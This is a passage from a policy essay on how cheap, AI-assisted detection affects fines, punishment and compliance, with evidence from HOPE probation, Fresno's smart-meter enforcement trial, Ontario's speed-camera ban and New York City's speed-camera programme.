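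Studies of long sentences give most of the support for this view. Under California's "three strikes" law, people with two serious convictions faced at least 25 years in prison for a third. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok found about 20 percent fewer arrests among these people than among similar people who had been tried for a second serious offence but convicted of a lesser one. Nagin accepts that the effect is real but considers it small for a threat of 25 years in prison. A study in Florida found almost no drop in offending when young people turned 18 and came under the adult courts. Nagin infers that the first months of a sentence deter far more than extra years on a long one.

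If he is right, the council in the earlier example has a better option. Suppose the elasticity of offending is 0.5 for the detection probability and 0.1 for the size of the fine. Cameras raise the detection probability tenfold, and the council cuts the fine from $300 to $30. Offences then fall from 100,000 to about 40,000, because drivers respond more to the cameras than to the smaller fine. The total burden falls from $300,000 to about $119,000, even though neither elasticity is close to 1, but the number of sanctions rises from 1,000 to about 4,000.

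Perhaps the best argument that cheap detection can reduce punishment relies on evidence about police officers, but AI systems deter people differently. Durlauf and Nagin think police prevent crime mainly by being visible. A patrol car outside a liquor store stops a robbery without an arrest. A hidden camera that sends a letter two weeks later cannot do this, although a signposted one might. Nagin also suggests people fear arrest partly because of what their family and neighbours will think, but a ticket in the post brings little shame.

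Durlauf and Nagin also doubted that better investigation would deter much crime, because most arrests depend on witnesses or physical evidence. Software that can match a face in a video to a name may have since weakened this argument, though it can deter only would-be offenders who know that the police use it.

### Swift, certain and mild punishment

Mark Kleiman, a scholar of drug and crime policy, argued that enforcement can reduce punishment even more by tipping a group from bad behaviour to good. In *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* (2009), he notes that the same teacher can end up with a well-behaved or badly behaved class depending on accidents at the start of the period. When everyone misbehaves, the teacher cannot punish them all, so each child is unlikely to be punished, but a child who misbehaves alone is almost certain to get into trouble.

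In a simple example, a probation office supervises 100 people and can punish at most 10 violations a week. Each person breaks the rules only if the chance of punishment is below 20 percent. If everyone breaks them, the chance is 10 percent, so they all keep doing it, and the office hands out 10 punishments every week. If the office borrows enough staff to punish 25 violations a week, the chance rises to 25 percent, everyone stops, and there is nobody to punish. The extra staff can then leave, because anyone who started again alone would face certain punishment. Kleiman and Beau Kilmer proved a general version, in which more enforcement capacity can lower both violations and the amount of punishment, and a temporary increase can have lasting effects.

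People are deterred at different thresholds, and only if they believe the threat. *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment* (2024), a theoretical paper, finds a similar threshold. In its model, an agency that can commit in advance should either monitor just enough to stop all infractions or never monitor. Such a commitment could be hard to keep, since an agency that catches nobody may have trouble defending its budget.

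In *When Brute Force Fails*, a report to the US Justice Department, Kleiman advises concentrating enforcement on particular offences, offenders or places and telling people directly what will happen to them if they offend. He also expects total punishment to rise and then fall as the punishment per crime increases, so that very lenient and very severe policies both produce less of it than a moderate one. Honolulu's speed cameras, which issue many warnings and few tickets, are close to the opposite of what he advises.

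The best-known test of these ideas, also in Honolulu, was Hawaii's Opportunity Probation with Enforcement, or HOPE, which Judge Steven Alm set up in 2004. Before HOPE, probation officers had often let people miss appointments and fail drug tests for months, then asked a judge to send them to prison for years. Under HOPE, the judge warned people at the outset that every violation would bring an immediate, short stay in jail, and officers tested them for drugs at random. In their 2009 evaluation, Angela Hawken and Kleiman randomly assigned 493 probationers to HOPE or ordinary probation and followed them for a year.

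| | HOPE | Ordinary probation |
|---|---|---|
| Missed appointments | 9% | 23% |
| Failed drug tests | 13% | 46% |
| Arrested for a new crime | 21% | 47% |
| Probation revoked | 7% | 15% |
| Average days of incarceration in sentences | 138 | 267 |

People on HOPE received more certain punishment but spent about half as many days behind bars, because the long prison terms they avoided outweighed their short jail stays.

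A larger trial did not reproduce this result. Pamela Lattimore and colleagues reported in 2016 on about 1,500 probationers in four counties, in Arkansas, Massachusetts, Oregon and Texas. The counties carried out the programme well by the researchers' standards, but about four in ten people were arrested again both in the programme and on ordinary probation. The only significant reduction was in arrests for drug offences. Ordinary probation in these counties may already have been stricter than in Honolulu, leaving less to gain, or Alm himself may have made a difference. The larger trial deserves more weight, and it suggests that Kleiman's idea can work only under some conditions, which nobody has yet identified.

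Besides detection, HOPE needed a judge to hear each case within days and a free jail bed. AI could make it cheaper to detect missed appointments, but a programme that detected every violation without changing anyone's behaviour would punish people more often. Braithwaite (2018), in *Minimally Sufficient Deterrence*, argues for restraint because deterrence works best when it leaves room for people to admit wrongdoing and take pride in obeying the law, and trying to maximise fear crowds this out.

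### Offenders who adapt

Becker's offenders choose only whether to commit an offence, but many real offenders can also change how they commit it. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) models a regulator that uses AI to monitor a firm. When the regulator detects and sanctions a harmful practice, the firm can stop, or it can pay to redesign the practice so that the regulator has to detect it again. Sanctions in the model are capped. The game can settle into full compliance, harm that lasts only until the regulator recognises it, or endless redesign.

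A simplified version shows why a moderate investment in AI can make things worse. A scam earns $500 a day until the regulator recognises it. The regulator then fines the operator $500, and a redesign costs $1,000, so starting again is worthwhile if the new version will last more than three days. If recognition takes ten days, the regulator sanctions the scam about 36 times a year. If better software cuts the time to four days, the number rises to about 91, but the scam still runs every day and victims lose as much as before. The operator gives up only when recognition takes less than three days.

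Jin and colleagues add that if firms use AI to make redesign cheaper, the regulator has to invest more to reach the threshold. If people must check what the software flags, false alarms take up their time, so the software's accuracy matters as much as how much it detects. Even a simple offence can require a lot of checking. Queensland's phone-detection cameras need about 24 human reviews for each fine.

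This result is theoretical, and it is unknown how common such thresholds are. It fits offences that are easy to disguise. *Adaptive Antitrust Agency Enforcement and the Use of AI* makes a similar argument about firms that keep redesigning unlawful conduct, and extends it to phishing, robocalls and investment scams. Speeding drivers have fewer ways to avoid detection, though some will cover a number plate or brake just before the camera.

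*Slippery Fish* (2021) provides some experimental support. It describes a randomised trial in Chile in which inspectors audited vendors selling illegal fish and mystery shoppers checked on the vendors daily. Predictable audits and very frequent audits worked less well because vendors learned to exploit loopholes. An information campaign aimed at consumers was almost as cost-effective as the audits. Cheap monitoring is often both frequent and predictable, so automated systems may be especially prone to this problem.

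### States that want money or obedience

The most serious objection is that a state may not be trying to minimise harm. It may want revenue or obedience. Becker's model can accommodate either goal, but its predictions change.

A state that wants revenue treats a fine as a price. Becker compared the best policy for society with that of a firm maximising its income. The firm charges more to customers who will buy anyway, whereas the best policy for society, when punishment is socially costly, is more lenient with people who respond little to penalties, since punishing them prevents few offences. So one sign that a town is seeking revenue would be that it puts its cameras where drivers keep speeding despite the fines, even if few people get hurt there.

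Suppose a town's cameras catch 10 percent of speeders. Drivers would commit 100,000 offences a month if the expected fine were zero, and that number falls in a straight line to zero as the expected fine rises to $20. The town chooses the fine that leaves it with the most money after paying to process the tickets.

| Cost of processing a ticket | Best fine for revenue | Offences | Sanctions | Total burden | Money left over |
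|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | $130 | 35,000 | 3,500 | $455,000 | $245,000 |
| $10 | $105 | 47,500 | 4,750 | $498,750 | $451,250 |

Cheaper processing leads this town to cut the fine, as Becker's state would. But the town does so to collect more fines, so speeding rises by more than a third and the total burden rises too. A falling fine alone does not show that a government is acting in the public interest.

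Legislatures often cap camera fines, and then a revenue-seeking town can adjust only the detection probability. With a $40 limit in the same example, it would earn the most by catching a quarter of speeders, which leaves 50,000 offences a month. Catching half would end speeding and bring in nothing, which a town that cared about safety would welcome. So even with free cameras, the revenue-seeking town would stop well short of perfect enforcement. It would prefer hidden cameras to signposted ones, and if drivers slowed down, it might move the cameras or lower the enforcement threshold.

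A state that wants obedience may treat criticism of the government, and other things that much of society values, as harm. It may also ignore what prisoners suffer and count only the cost of guards and cells. Ignoring that suffering makes b smaller in Becker's equation, and he showed that a smaller b leads to harsher penalties and fewer offences. Cheap detection would still give such a state some reason to ease its penalties, but no reason to tolerate criticism that was cheap to find.

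Such a state could end up imposing very few sanctions. If people are frightened enough, the elasticity of offending is high and better detection reduces arrests. This also happens in the most hopeful version of the speeding example, but here the low number of arrests would reflect fear.

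## The case that voters, laws and budgets set the level of enforcement

In Becker's model, a single state picks both the fine and the probability of detection, but few real officials control both. A city council buys the cameras, a legislature caps the fines, judges hear the appeals, and voters can remove whoever approved the scheme. On a third view, these decisions usually set the level of enforcement, rather than the cost of detection. If so, states will leave much of the new capacity they get from AI unused.

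Part of the argument is that staff, courts and prisons can limit enforcement even when detection is easy. Honolulu's speed cameras produced hardly any tickets at first because the state lacked the staff and courtrooms to process more. According to CTV News Toronto's *Toronto speed camera near High Park issued $2.2M worth of tickets*, staff switched off a camera on Parkside Drive for part of the day so that they could keep up, and it still produced 21,252 tickets in ten months. In 2011 the US Supreme Court upheld an order that California cut its prison population to 137.5 percent of design capacity, a limit that applied regardless of how many offenders its police found.

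Someone who thinks cost is the main limit could reply that these are still limits of cost, only at a later stage of enforcement. A city with more reviewers could send more tickets, and AI may soon do much of the reviewing. But the third view also holds that governments stop because people will not put up with more enforcement, and cheaper software would not remove that limit. A Californian city ended up testing this claim when it tried to save water.

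### Fresno's water meters

Since the mid-1990s, Fresno has limited summer lawn watering to three nights a week. Five part-time inspectors enforced the rule and issued 3,113 fines in 2016. That summer 68 percent of households broke the rule at least once, and the city penalised about 0.4 percent of violations. It could have caught the rest, because by 2013 every single-family home had a smart meter that reported water use every fifteen minutes, but the city used the readings only for billing and finding leaks.

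In *Man vs. Machine*, Browne, Gazze and colleagues (2023) study Fresno's use of the meters for enforcement from July to September 2018. They worked with the city to assign nearly 100,000 households at random to one of twelve groups. Some groups stayed under the water cops. In the others, software flagged any household that used more than 300, 500 or 700 gallons in a banned hour, depending on the group.

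The groups also faced different fines. On the standard schedule, a household got a warning in its first month with a violation, a $50 fine in its second and a $100 fine in its third. Other groups faced half or a quarter of those sums. The city penalised each household for at most one violation a month, and wrote to every household beforehand to explain which method and fines applied.

| | Water cops | Smart meters |
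|---|---|---|
| Households fined | 0.1% | 14.3% |
| Violations per household per month | 3.7 | 3.1 |
| Households with a violation in a given month | 51% | 47% |
| Average fine per household per month | $0.03 | $2.35 |
| Customers phoning the utility in a given month | 0.2% | 1.0% |

Violations fell by 17 percent and water use by about 3 percent. The share of violations that the city could detect rose about 250-fold, from 0.4 to 100 percent, which allows a rough estimate of the elasticity of offending. If offences vary as p^(−e), where p is the share detected, then e = −ln(0.83) / ln(250), or about 0.03. Each of the roughly eight doublings in detection therefore cut violations by a little over 2 percent. With the elasticity of 0.3 that Durlauf and Nagin report for police numbers, violations would have fallen by about 80 percent.

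The true long-run figure is probably higher. Many households set their sprinkler timers at the start of summer and may not have bothered to change them for a three-month trial. The water saving rose from 1.5 percent in July to 4 percent in September and was still growing when the trial ended. People also respond to the risk they perceive, and few can have known how rarely the water cops caught anyone. Two-thirds of the metered households had the looser 500- or 700-gallon limits, so the meters did not flag many of their violations. Under the city's intended 300-gallon limit and standard fines, water use fell by 6.3 percent. The starting figure is also uncertain. Browne and colleagues describe the 0.4 percent once as a share of violations and once as a share of households, though the number of fines fits the first better.

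None of this brings the elasticity close to 1, the level at which better detection stops adding to the total burden. Even a programme that halved violations would imply an elasticity of about 0.13. An elasticity of 1 would have required violations to fall by 99.6 percent.

The size of the fine made little difference. Households facing a quarter of the standard fine saved about as much water as those facing the full fine, and they complained nearly as often. This fits the research on certainty and severity. However, fines appeared on the following month's bill and the city charged them for only two months, so many households may hardly have noticed the amounts.

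Calls to complain about or dispute a penalty rose by 1,102 percent. The utility fell so far behind that the city suspended penalties for the first twelve days of August. Callers blamed faulty meters, worried about their lawns and objected to the use of their data. Many also called their council members, some of whom raised fears of "Big Brother". The day after the trial ended, the city stopped issuing fines and did not resume until May 2020. In April 2019 the council voted unanimously to bar fines based on meter readings. It also halved the maximum fine to $100, allowed more hours of watering and raised the hourly limit to 400 gallons.

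The relaxed rules partly support the argument that strict enforcement pushes legislators to fix bad laws. But the council gave up strict enforcement in the same vote, so Fresno ended up with a looser rule and the same enforcement gap as before.

The 1,102 percent increase started from a very low base. Arnold Ventures, a foundation that helped to fund the trial and has reviewed it, reports that 1 percent of customers phoned in a given month, up from 0.2 percent. Wealthy households and heavy water users made a disproportionate share of the calls, so the council may have been responding to a small and unrepresentative group. Browne and colleagues and their partners in the city interpret the calls as the cause of the cancellation, but this is hard to test with a single city. Fresno was also a difficult place for the trial. A taxpayers' group had sued in 2006 to keep meters out of homes, and the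 city agreed to bill by meter only after state and federal authorities threatened its water supply.

### Ontario's speed cameras

Ontario's government stopped a much larger programme. From the end of 2019 the province let municipalities put speed cameras near schools and in other designated safety zones, and more than 40 did so, installing over 700, according to the Government of Ontario's *Replacing speed cameras with traffic-calming measures*. In early September 2025 the premier, Doug Ford, began attacking the cameras as a "cash grab". On 14 November a provincial law stopped them from issuing tickets.

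Speed cameras can issue more tickets than police patrols could. One Toronto camera issued more than 65,000 and collected nearly $7 million, according to The Safety Mag's *Municipal speed cameras banned in Ontario*. The City of Toronto found that its cameras recorded 94,243 infractions in a month when all 150 were running for the first time. In Vaughan, north of Toronto, new cameras produced 32,006 tickets in three weeks. CP24 (2025) reported that the council then paused fines, even though average speeds had fallen by nearly 20 percent. The council ended the programme in September. Vaughan's mayor, Steven Del Duca, had introduced the law allowing the cameras in 2017, when he was Ontario's transport minister.

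By early September, Toronto had received more than 800 reports that year of vandalism to its speed cameras, mostly graffiti and other minor damage, according to CP24. People damaged 16 cameras in a single night and cut down at least one, according to Global News' *16 Toronto speed cameras damaged overnight, police say* (2025). The cameras had also recorded Ontario cabinet ministers' vehicles speeding more than 20 times, according to Global News' *As speed cameras are banned in Ontario* (2025).

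The evidence contradicts Ford's argument that the cameras did not work. SickKids' *Automated speed enforcement significantly reduces speeding in Toronto school zones* describes a study of 250 school zones between 2020 and 2022, in which cameras cut the number of speeding vehicles by 45 percent. Speeding returned to its old level when the city moved the cameras elsewhere. It also rose after the ban. At 104 former camera sites, the share of vehicles travelling at least 11 km/h over the limit went from 2.0 to 8.1 percent, according to the City of Toronto's *Safety Impacts of Cancellation of the ASE Program* (2026). The city opposed the ban and measured speeds differently afterwards, but its staff compared the two methods and found a difference of less than 1 km/h. Fatal collisions are too rare to show an effect yet. There were 25 across the city in the six months from December 2025, and between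 16 and 25 in the same months of each of the previous four years.

So the province gave up cheap enforcement that was working. It is less clear whether most voters wanted this. In a survey by the Canadian Automobile Association, 73 percent of respondents supported speed cameras in targeted zones. But when an Abacus Data poll reported by CP24 asked people to choose between cameras and other measures, such as speed bumps and more police, 50 percent chose the other measures and 33 percent chose cameras. People can support cameras and still prefer alternatives, and Ford's government offered $210 million for alternatives.

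Toronto had a financial reason to keep its cameras. Its mayor, Olivia Chow, said that the fines helped to pay for more than 900 crossing guards and 18 police officers, and that the city would have to lay off about 100 workers who processed the tickets. Even so, the city had been planning to ticket less. The City of Toronto's *Automated Speed Enforcement Program Update* (2025) set out larger warning signs, a gap of at least seven days before the same camera could ticket a driver again, and camera hours of 7 a.m. to 9 p.m. on weekdays only. The shorter hours alone would have cut fines by $24.3 million a year. They were to start on 15 November, one day after the ban.

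The ban ended the tickets but not all the monitoring. According to the Fort Frances Times' *Feeling the need for speed*, Brampton's 185 cameras still record drivers' speeds, but the city can use the data only to count vehicles and measure speeds.

### Licence plate readers and China's fines

The complaints in Fresno and Ontario followed penalties, but many people in the United States now object to cameras that have never led to them being penalised. Automated licence plate readers record passing cars so that police can search for a vehicle or receive an alert when it appears. Flock Safety, the largest supplier, has cameras in more than 6,000 communities that read about 20 billion plates a month, according to Carscoops' *AI Cameras Read 20 Billion License Plates A Month*. Flock's chief executive says the cameras played a role in about a million arrests last year, though he has an interest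 in reporting a high number and does not say how many of those arrests police would have made anyway.

Since 2021, 214 cities and counties have dropped Flock's surveillance cameras, 90 of them in August 2026, according to the anti-surveillance group Secure Justice (TechSpot, *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace*, 2026). The opposition includes Republicans as well as civil liberties groups (Smalley, *Where the backlash against Flock Safety is having the biggest impact*, 2026). Florida barred plate readers from state highways, and the governor of Texas stopped state agencies from paying for Flock cameras. Misuse by police drove much of the anger. In Lufkin, Texas, a grand jury indicted one officer on 100 felony charges. Los Angeles police let their contract lapse in a dispute over who owned the data, after an audit alleged that they had investigated 161 car owners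 in two months because Flock had wrongly flagged their cars as stolen.

By December more than 280 law enforcement agencies had left Flock, and the company was cutting 391 jobs, nearly 30 percent of its staff, according to the local outlet Focal News' *Flock Safety cuts 391 jobs* (2026). But those agencies amount to under 5 percent of the communities Flock lists as users. Secure Justice's *Flock Termination Tracker* also counts suspensions and contracts that agencies declined to renew, and an agency that leaves Flock may buy plate readers from another company. Los Angeles was still negotiating with Flock in September.

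Governments that do not face competitive elections sometimes restrain automated fines too. China's revised Administrative Penalty Law, in force since July 2021, requires agencies that collect evidence by camera to have the equipment legally and technically reviewed, mark it with clear signs and publish its location. Officials must check each record before using it as evidence. The law also bars finance departments from passing fines back to the agencies that imposed them and forbids linking fines to staff appraisals. Earlier that year, Chinese media reported that cameras at one motorway fork in Foshan had caught about 620,000 drivers in roughly a year, for fines of around 120 million yuan.

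In 2024 the State Council, China's cabinet, told local governments to remove unlawful or unnecessary enforcement cameras by the end of the year, which suggests that some had kept them despite the law. Central officials have reason to stop local ones from fining motorists to raise money, since public anger over the fines can spread to the whole government. These rules cover evidence for administrative penalties and do little to limit surveillance of the government's critics.

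### Whether backlash protects unpopular groups

Drivers and homeowners are numerous, they vote, and they can see from a ticket or a fine on the water bill exactly what the government has done to them. People punished for other things often lack some of these advantages.

Suppose a city used its meters only against 500 households that most residents disliked or never thought about. In the Fresno trial, roughly one in six households that received an automated warning phoned the utility. At that rate, those 500 households would make fewer than a hundred calls in a summer, compared with the 4,090 extra calls that Browne and colleagues estimate for a citywide programme. A council could easily ignore so few calls, even if the fines were ruinous.

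Research that Browne and colleagues cite suggests that voters can punish or reward enforcement. In Brazil, Fernanda Brollo and colleagues studied a cash benefit for poor families who keep their children in school. The president's allies lost votes where more families had received penalties shortly before an election, and enforcement was weaker before elections in towns where allied mayors could run again. Poor people can therefore restrain a government if there are enough of them and they vote. In Italy, Lorenzo Casaburi and Ugo Troiano studied a programme that used aerial photographs to find buildings missing from the tax register. Mayors were more likely to win re-election where the programme had found more of these buildings. Most voters paid their taxes, and they seem to have approved of catching people who didn't.

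Public opinion can also increase enforcement. The clearest case is the harsher policy that drove most of the growth in American imprisonment. The people most affected had little say in it, because all but two states bar prisoners from voting and immigrants without citizenship cannot vote in national elections.

### Arrests and prisoners over forty years

If cheap surveillance reliably produced more coercion, arrests and imprisonment should have grown as cameras, DNA databases and phone tracking spread. FBI arrest estimates and the Bureau of Justice Statistics' counts of state and federal prisoners provide a rough check.

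| | Arrests in the year | Prisoners |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 10.4 million | 330,000 |
| 1997 | 15.3 million | 1.2 million |
| 2009 | 13.7 million | 1.6 million |
| 2019 | 10.1 million | 1.4 million |

Arrests fell by a third between 1997 and 2019, and arrests per person fell by nearly half, even though surveillance became far cheaper. Most of the prison population's growth to its peak came before 1997, when mobile phones and plate readers were not yet common. The prison population began to fall after 2009, partly because of the court order against California.

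The table counts against the idea that cheap surveillance increases every kind of coercion, and it suggests that politics and crime rates have affected arrests and imprisonment more than surveillance has. It does not show that surveillance reduced arrests, because crime fell over the same period, several states legalised marijuana, and many police forces made fewer arrests for minor offences. Arrests might have fallen further without the new tools.

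It is weaker evidence about fines, because the FBI's arrest figures leave out traffic violations, including all speed camera tickets. AI has also cut costs least in custody. Every figure in the table is consistent with the view that cheap detection will bring many more fines but few more prisoners.

### Where the three views part

People disagree about how far enforcement changes behaviour partly because the evidence covers different lengths of time. The drop in Fresno was small, but the trial lasted only three months. At Ottawa's original pilot cameras, the share of drivers obeying the limit rose from 16 percent to 87 percent over four years, according to Global News. A programme may have to last through a first year of heavy ticketing before drivers adapt enough for the number of tickets to fall. Vaughan stopped fining people within months, so nobody knows whether its tickets would have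 fallen. A city that sends warnings first and starts with a generous threshold may give drivers time to adapt before voters lose patience.

People also disagree about whether the later steps of the chain will keep limiting enforcement. Those who see cost as the main limit expect AI to clear one backlog after another. Software could answer complaint calls, for example. In Fresno, the backlog of calls showed that something was wrong, and a city with an automated complaints line might have fined people all summer without noticing the problem. Hearings before a judge and prison cells would be much harder to automate.

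The level of enforcement also depends on who sets the threshold. When Toronto's cameras were running, 2.0 percent of vehicles at the 104 sites were travelling at least 11 km/h over the limit, and another 18.4 percent were 1 to 10 km/h over. Ticketing both groups would have produced about ten times as many tickets as ticketing only the faster one, with the same cameras, if drivers had not slowed down. Fresno's council raised its threshold after residents complained, while Chicago lowered its threshold for speed cameras in 2021, when it was short of money. If officials can change a threshold without publicity, voters may not notice until tickets arrive.

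The last dispute is over whether rules can still limit enforcement once it is cheap. High costs restrain every government, even those that don't want to be restrained, but a rule lasts only until somebody changes it. Ontario allowed speed cameras in 2017 and banned them in 2025, and a later government could bring them back with another bill. Equipment would not be much of an obstacle, since Brampton never switched its cameras off. Some rules have lasted, though. New York's state legislature still controls how many speed cameras the city may use, and American police still need a warrant for most phone location records, although they now ask for far more of them.

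## What traffic cameras show about fines and compliance

New York City's speed cameras provide one of the longest records of what happens to penalties when catching people becomes cheap. The city has mailed tickets from them since January 2014. The state legislature has enlarged the programme three times, and the city can now run it through 2030. By contrast, Fresno stopped issuing fines based on water meter readings, and Ontario banned its speed cameras, before anyone could see whether the fines would eventually decline.

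New York City's speed cameras stand near schools, and the owner of a car that passes one at more than 10 miles per hour over the limit gets a $50 ticket. By 2023 the city had 2,277 cameras, and daily tickets per camera had fallen by 94 percent since 2014, according to the city transport department's *New York City Automated Speed Enforcement Program 2024 Report*. The city still issued about 5.9 million tickets that year. People can cite the fall in tickets per camera as evidence that cameras make drivers obey, or the total as evidence that they multiply penalties.

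### Tickets in New York year by year

In *Super Speeders*, Moran counted the tickets in the city's open records for fiscal years 2014 to 2023. Each fiscal year runs from July to June and is named for the year it ends in. The last two figures in the table come from the finance department's annual reports.

| Fiscal year | Speed camera tickets | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 89,759 | First tickets in January, in up to 20 school zones |
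| 2015 | 839,197 | Up to 140 zones |
| 2016 | 1,253,512 | |
| 2017 | 1,400,614 | |
| 2018 | 1,132,367 | |
| 2019 | 1,098,298 | |
| 2020 | 3,809,496 | Up to 750 zones, 6 a.m. to 10 p.m. on weekdays |
| 2021 | 4,153,221 | |
| 2022 | 4,706,070 | |
| 2023 | 6,948,861 | Day and night, all week, from August 2022 |
| 2024 | about 5.6 million | |
| 2025 | about 4.9 million | |

The 2023 figure may be too high. New York City reported a 35 percent rise from the year before, which would make it about 6.4 million. The city's totals for the early years are less reliable than Moran's. NYC DOT's *Automated Speed Enforcement Program Report 2014-2017* (2018) counts 3.5 million tickets through 2017, and its *New York City Automated Speed Enforcement Program 2014–2020* report counts 7.5 million through 2020. That leaves 4 million for 2018 through 2020, but the city issued 4.4 million in 2020 alone, so the two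 totals cannot both be right.

Tickets jumped each time the legislature allowed more zones or longer hours, and fell when the programme stopped growing. They dropped by 22 percent from 2017 to 2019, and by between 23 and 29 percent from 2023 to 2025. So drivers did respond, but never by enough to offset an expansion, and the 2025 total is about four and a half times the 2019 total.

The expansion allows a rough estimate of the elasticity of offending with respect to detection. In 2019 the city had about 140 cameras running for perhaps ten hours on each of 180 school days. By 2025 it had about 2,200 running all the time, so camera-hours rose about 75-fold. If the probability of detection rose as much and tickets rose 4.5-fold, the elasticity would be about 0.65. That is probably too high, because the extra hours included quiet nights and the extra cameras went to streets with less speeding,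 so the chance of catching a speeder rose less than 75-fold. Either way, the elasticity is below 1, as it was in Fresno.

New York's programme detected violations cheaply. It cost $659 million over the ten fiscal years to 2023, or about $26 per ticket on Moran's count.

### What the 94 percent fall measures

The New York City Comptroller's 2024 audit, *New York City Department of Transportation's Speed Camera Program*, found that a typical fixed site produced 123 tickets a day in 2014 and fewer than 10 in 2022. The department describes the drop in tickets per camera as a drop in speeding, but some of the decline in tickets would have happened even if no driver had slowed down.

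The city put its first cameras where speeding and crashes were worst. In zones that got their first camera in 2019, that camera issued an average of 455 tickets in its first week, compared with 68 in zones that got one in 2020. Adding hundreds of cameras like the later ones lowers the average per camera. NYC DOT's other explanation is that drivers had started to slow down everywhere because a camera might be anywhere. Its figures do not separate the two effects.

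Following the same cameras over time avoids this problem. Those installed in 2014 and 2015 issued 104 tickets a day in their first month and 35 a day in their eighteenth, a fall of two-thirds. The 2020 cameras fell from 68 tickets a week to 37 a week over eighteen weeks. Tickets fell much further on some main roads, including by 89 percent on Union Turnpike in Queens by the end of 2020, but the city chose which roads to list.

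However, cameras operated only around the school day in 2014 and around the clock in 2023, so tickets per hour of operation fell by more than 94 percent.

When New York City's speed cameras ran only during school hours, drivers seem to have learned the schedule. NYC DOT found in 2018 that the share of vehicles going at least 11 miles per hour over the limit was 146 percent higher when the cameras were off. Some of that difference would exist anyway, since emptier roads at night make speeding easier.

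In August 2022, the first month the speed cameras ran around the clock, tickets nearly doubled from the month before. By November they had fallen from about 755,000 a month to 565,000, according to the Bronx Times' *More than 435K speed camera violations were issued in the Bronx*. In the first three months, the cameras issued roughly a million night and weekend tickets that the old law would not have allowed, according to Streetsblog's *Speed Camera Update* (2022). Over the following two years, tickets in the new hours fell by 40 percent. This is the clearest small-scale example of the pattern across the whole programme, in which tickets rose sharply and then showed a real decline, but stayed far above zero.

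### The $50 fine and the drivers who ignore it

New York's legislature deliberately made a camera ticket much milder than one from a police officer.

| | Camera | Police officer |
|---|---|---|
| Fine | $50 | $90 to $600 for a first offence, plus an $88 surcharge |
| Licence points | None | 4 to 11 |
| Insurance | Insurers may not raise the price | The price may rise |
| Repeat offences | Same $50 each time | Suspension after four tickets in 18 months |

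The mild penalty seems to be enough for most drivers. Of the 2.5 million vehicles ticketed in 2023, 74 percent got only one or two tickets. NYC DOT takes this as evidence that drivers learn quickly, but it isn't conclusive, because someone who drives through the city once a year may also get only one ticket.

At the other end, 68,881 vehicles, 2.8 percent of those ticketed, got ten or more tickets. Subtracting everyone else's tickets from the total leaves these vehicles with about 19 percent of all tickets, or roughly 16 each. Moran found no vehicle with 100 tickets in a single year before fiscal 2020. In fiscal 2023 there were 186 such vehicles, one with 373 tickets. When the city extended the cameras' hours, tickets per hour of operation fell by about a third overall, but Moran found no such drop among these extreme cases.

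A flat fine does little to deter someone who does not pay it. Streetsblog's *Data Analysis* (2026), by a street-safety advocate, found that 14,707 vehicles received 16 or more speed camera tickets in 2025, and that half of those vehicles had overdue fines that had gone to judgment. *Even More New Yorkers Are Driving Like Absolute Sociopaths* (Robbins, 2026) reports that more than 16,500 vehicles had reached 16 tickets by August 2026, 12 percent more than in all of 2025.

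The police rarely stop these drivers. Vehicles with 16 or more camera tickets received 8.2 percent of the camera tickets for speeding but only 1.8 percent of police tickets. Because the two systems work separately, the city does not send officers to look for the cars it knows speed most. Streetsblog's analyst wants the police to find them using licence plate readers connected to the ticket records, which would turn a record of small fines into a list of people for officers to stop.

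New York City will start requiring speed-limiting devices in the cars of the worst repeat offenders in 2027, according to Streetsblog's *Automatic Speed Enforcement Archives*. NYC DOT has argued for such a device because it stops the car from speeding no matter who is driving. The device is a harsher intervention than a $50 ticket, but it will apply to perhaps one in a hundred ticketed vehicles, and the city could not have identified them without the cameras.

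### Hidden plates

Some drivers keep the cameras from identifying them by covering or defacing their plates, using fake ones or driving with none. Reviewers rejected about 10 percent of recorded events when the programme began and 45 percent by 2023. NYC DOT attributes about two-thirds of the 2023 rejections to plate fraud.

At these rates, the cameras recorded nearly 11 million events in 2023, and more than 3 million of them went unpunished because the plates were unreadable. With readable plates, the city would have issued around 9 million tickets instead of 5.9 million. The fall in tickets since 2014 therefore exaggerates the fall in speeding. If reviewers had approved the same share of events in 2023 as in 2014, tickets per camera would have fallen by about 90 percent rather than 94.

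Plate fraud is a real example of the behavior in Jin and colleagues' model, where some offenders would rather pay to avoid detection than stop. It also shows how cheap enforcement of one rule can lead to heavier enforcement of another. In 2024 the legislature sharply raised the penalties for plate fraud. NYC DOT has also suggested letting agencies share speed camera photographs, including with toll authorities, to find the cars involved. Without a warrant or subpoena, the city can currently use the photographs only for speed enforcement.

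The Comptroller's audit shows that drivers are not responsible for every rejected event. The city's contractor, Verra, decides which events to discard, and the transport department did not check those decisions. Auditors reviewed 195 of them and found that Verra had made a mistake in 12 and could not justify another 11.

### What a ticket does to a driver

Ticket counts cannot show how much of the decline the tickets caused. Dušek and Traxler (2022), in *Learning from Law Enforcement*, used speed cameras in a Czech town that recorded every passing car, speeding or not. This let them compare drivers who were just fast enough to get a ticket with drivers who were very slightly slower and got none. The two groups should otherwise be nearly identical, so any later difference is probably due to the ticket.

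Drivers who got a ticket cut their speeding by about a third, and their rate of further ticketable offences fell by 70 percent. The effect appeared immediately and was still there two years later. Larger fines added little, though that estimate was imprecise. This is consistent with Nagin's view that being caught matters more than the size of the penalty, and it suggests that New York's small fine is not the main reason drivers there keep getting tickets.

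If one ticket deters most drivers for years, the number of tickets should fall as a city runs out of drivers who have never had one. New York doesn't run out of such drivers. Half of its 2023 tickets went to vehicles registered outside the city, up from 41 percent in October 2021, according to NYC DOT's *New York City Automated Speed Enforcement Program 2022 Report* (2022). A small town with mostly local traffic might see its tickets fall much further.

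The best evidence on crashes from New York compares streets with and without cameras. On streets that got cameras in 2022, injuries and deaths fell by 3 percent between 2021 and 2023, while they rose by 11 percent on stretches of the same roads more than a quarter-mile from any camera. The switch to round-the-clock operation is a cleaner test because the cameras' hours changed but their locations didn't. Over a year, night and weekend injuries fell by 7.6 percent near the cameras and rose by 1.4 percent on streets without them. Injuries near the cameras rose by 3.7 percent during the hours already covered before the switch. NYC DOT is assessing its own programme, but a separate longitudinal study of the 2019–2021 expansion found 14 percent fewer crashes, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Deployment of Fixed Speed Cameras in New York City Reduced Traffic Crashes* (2025).

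### England and Wales

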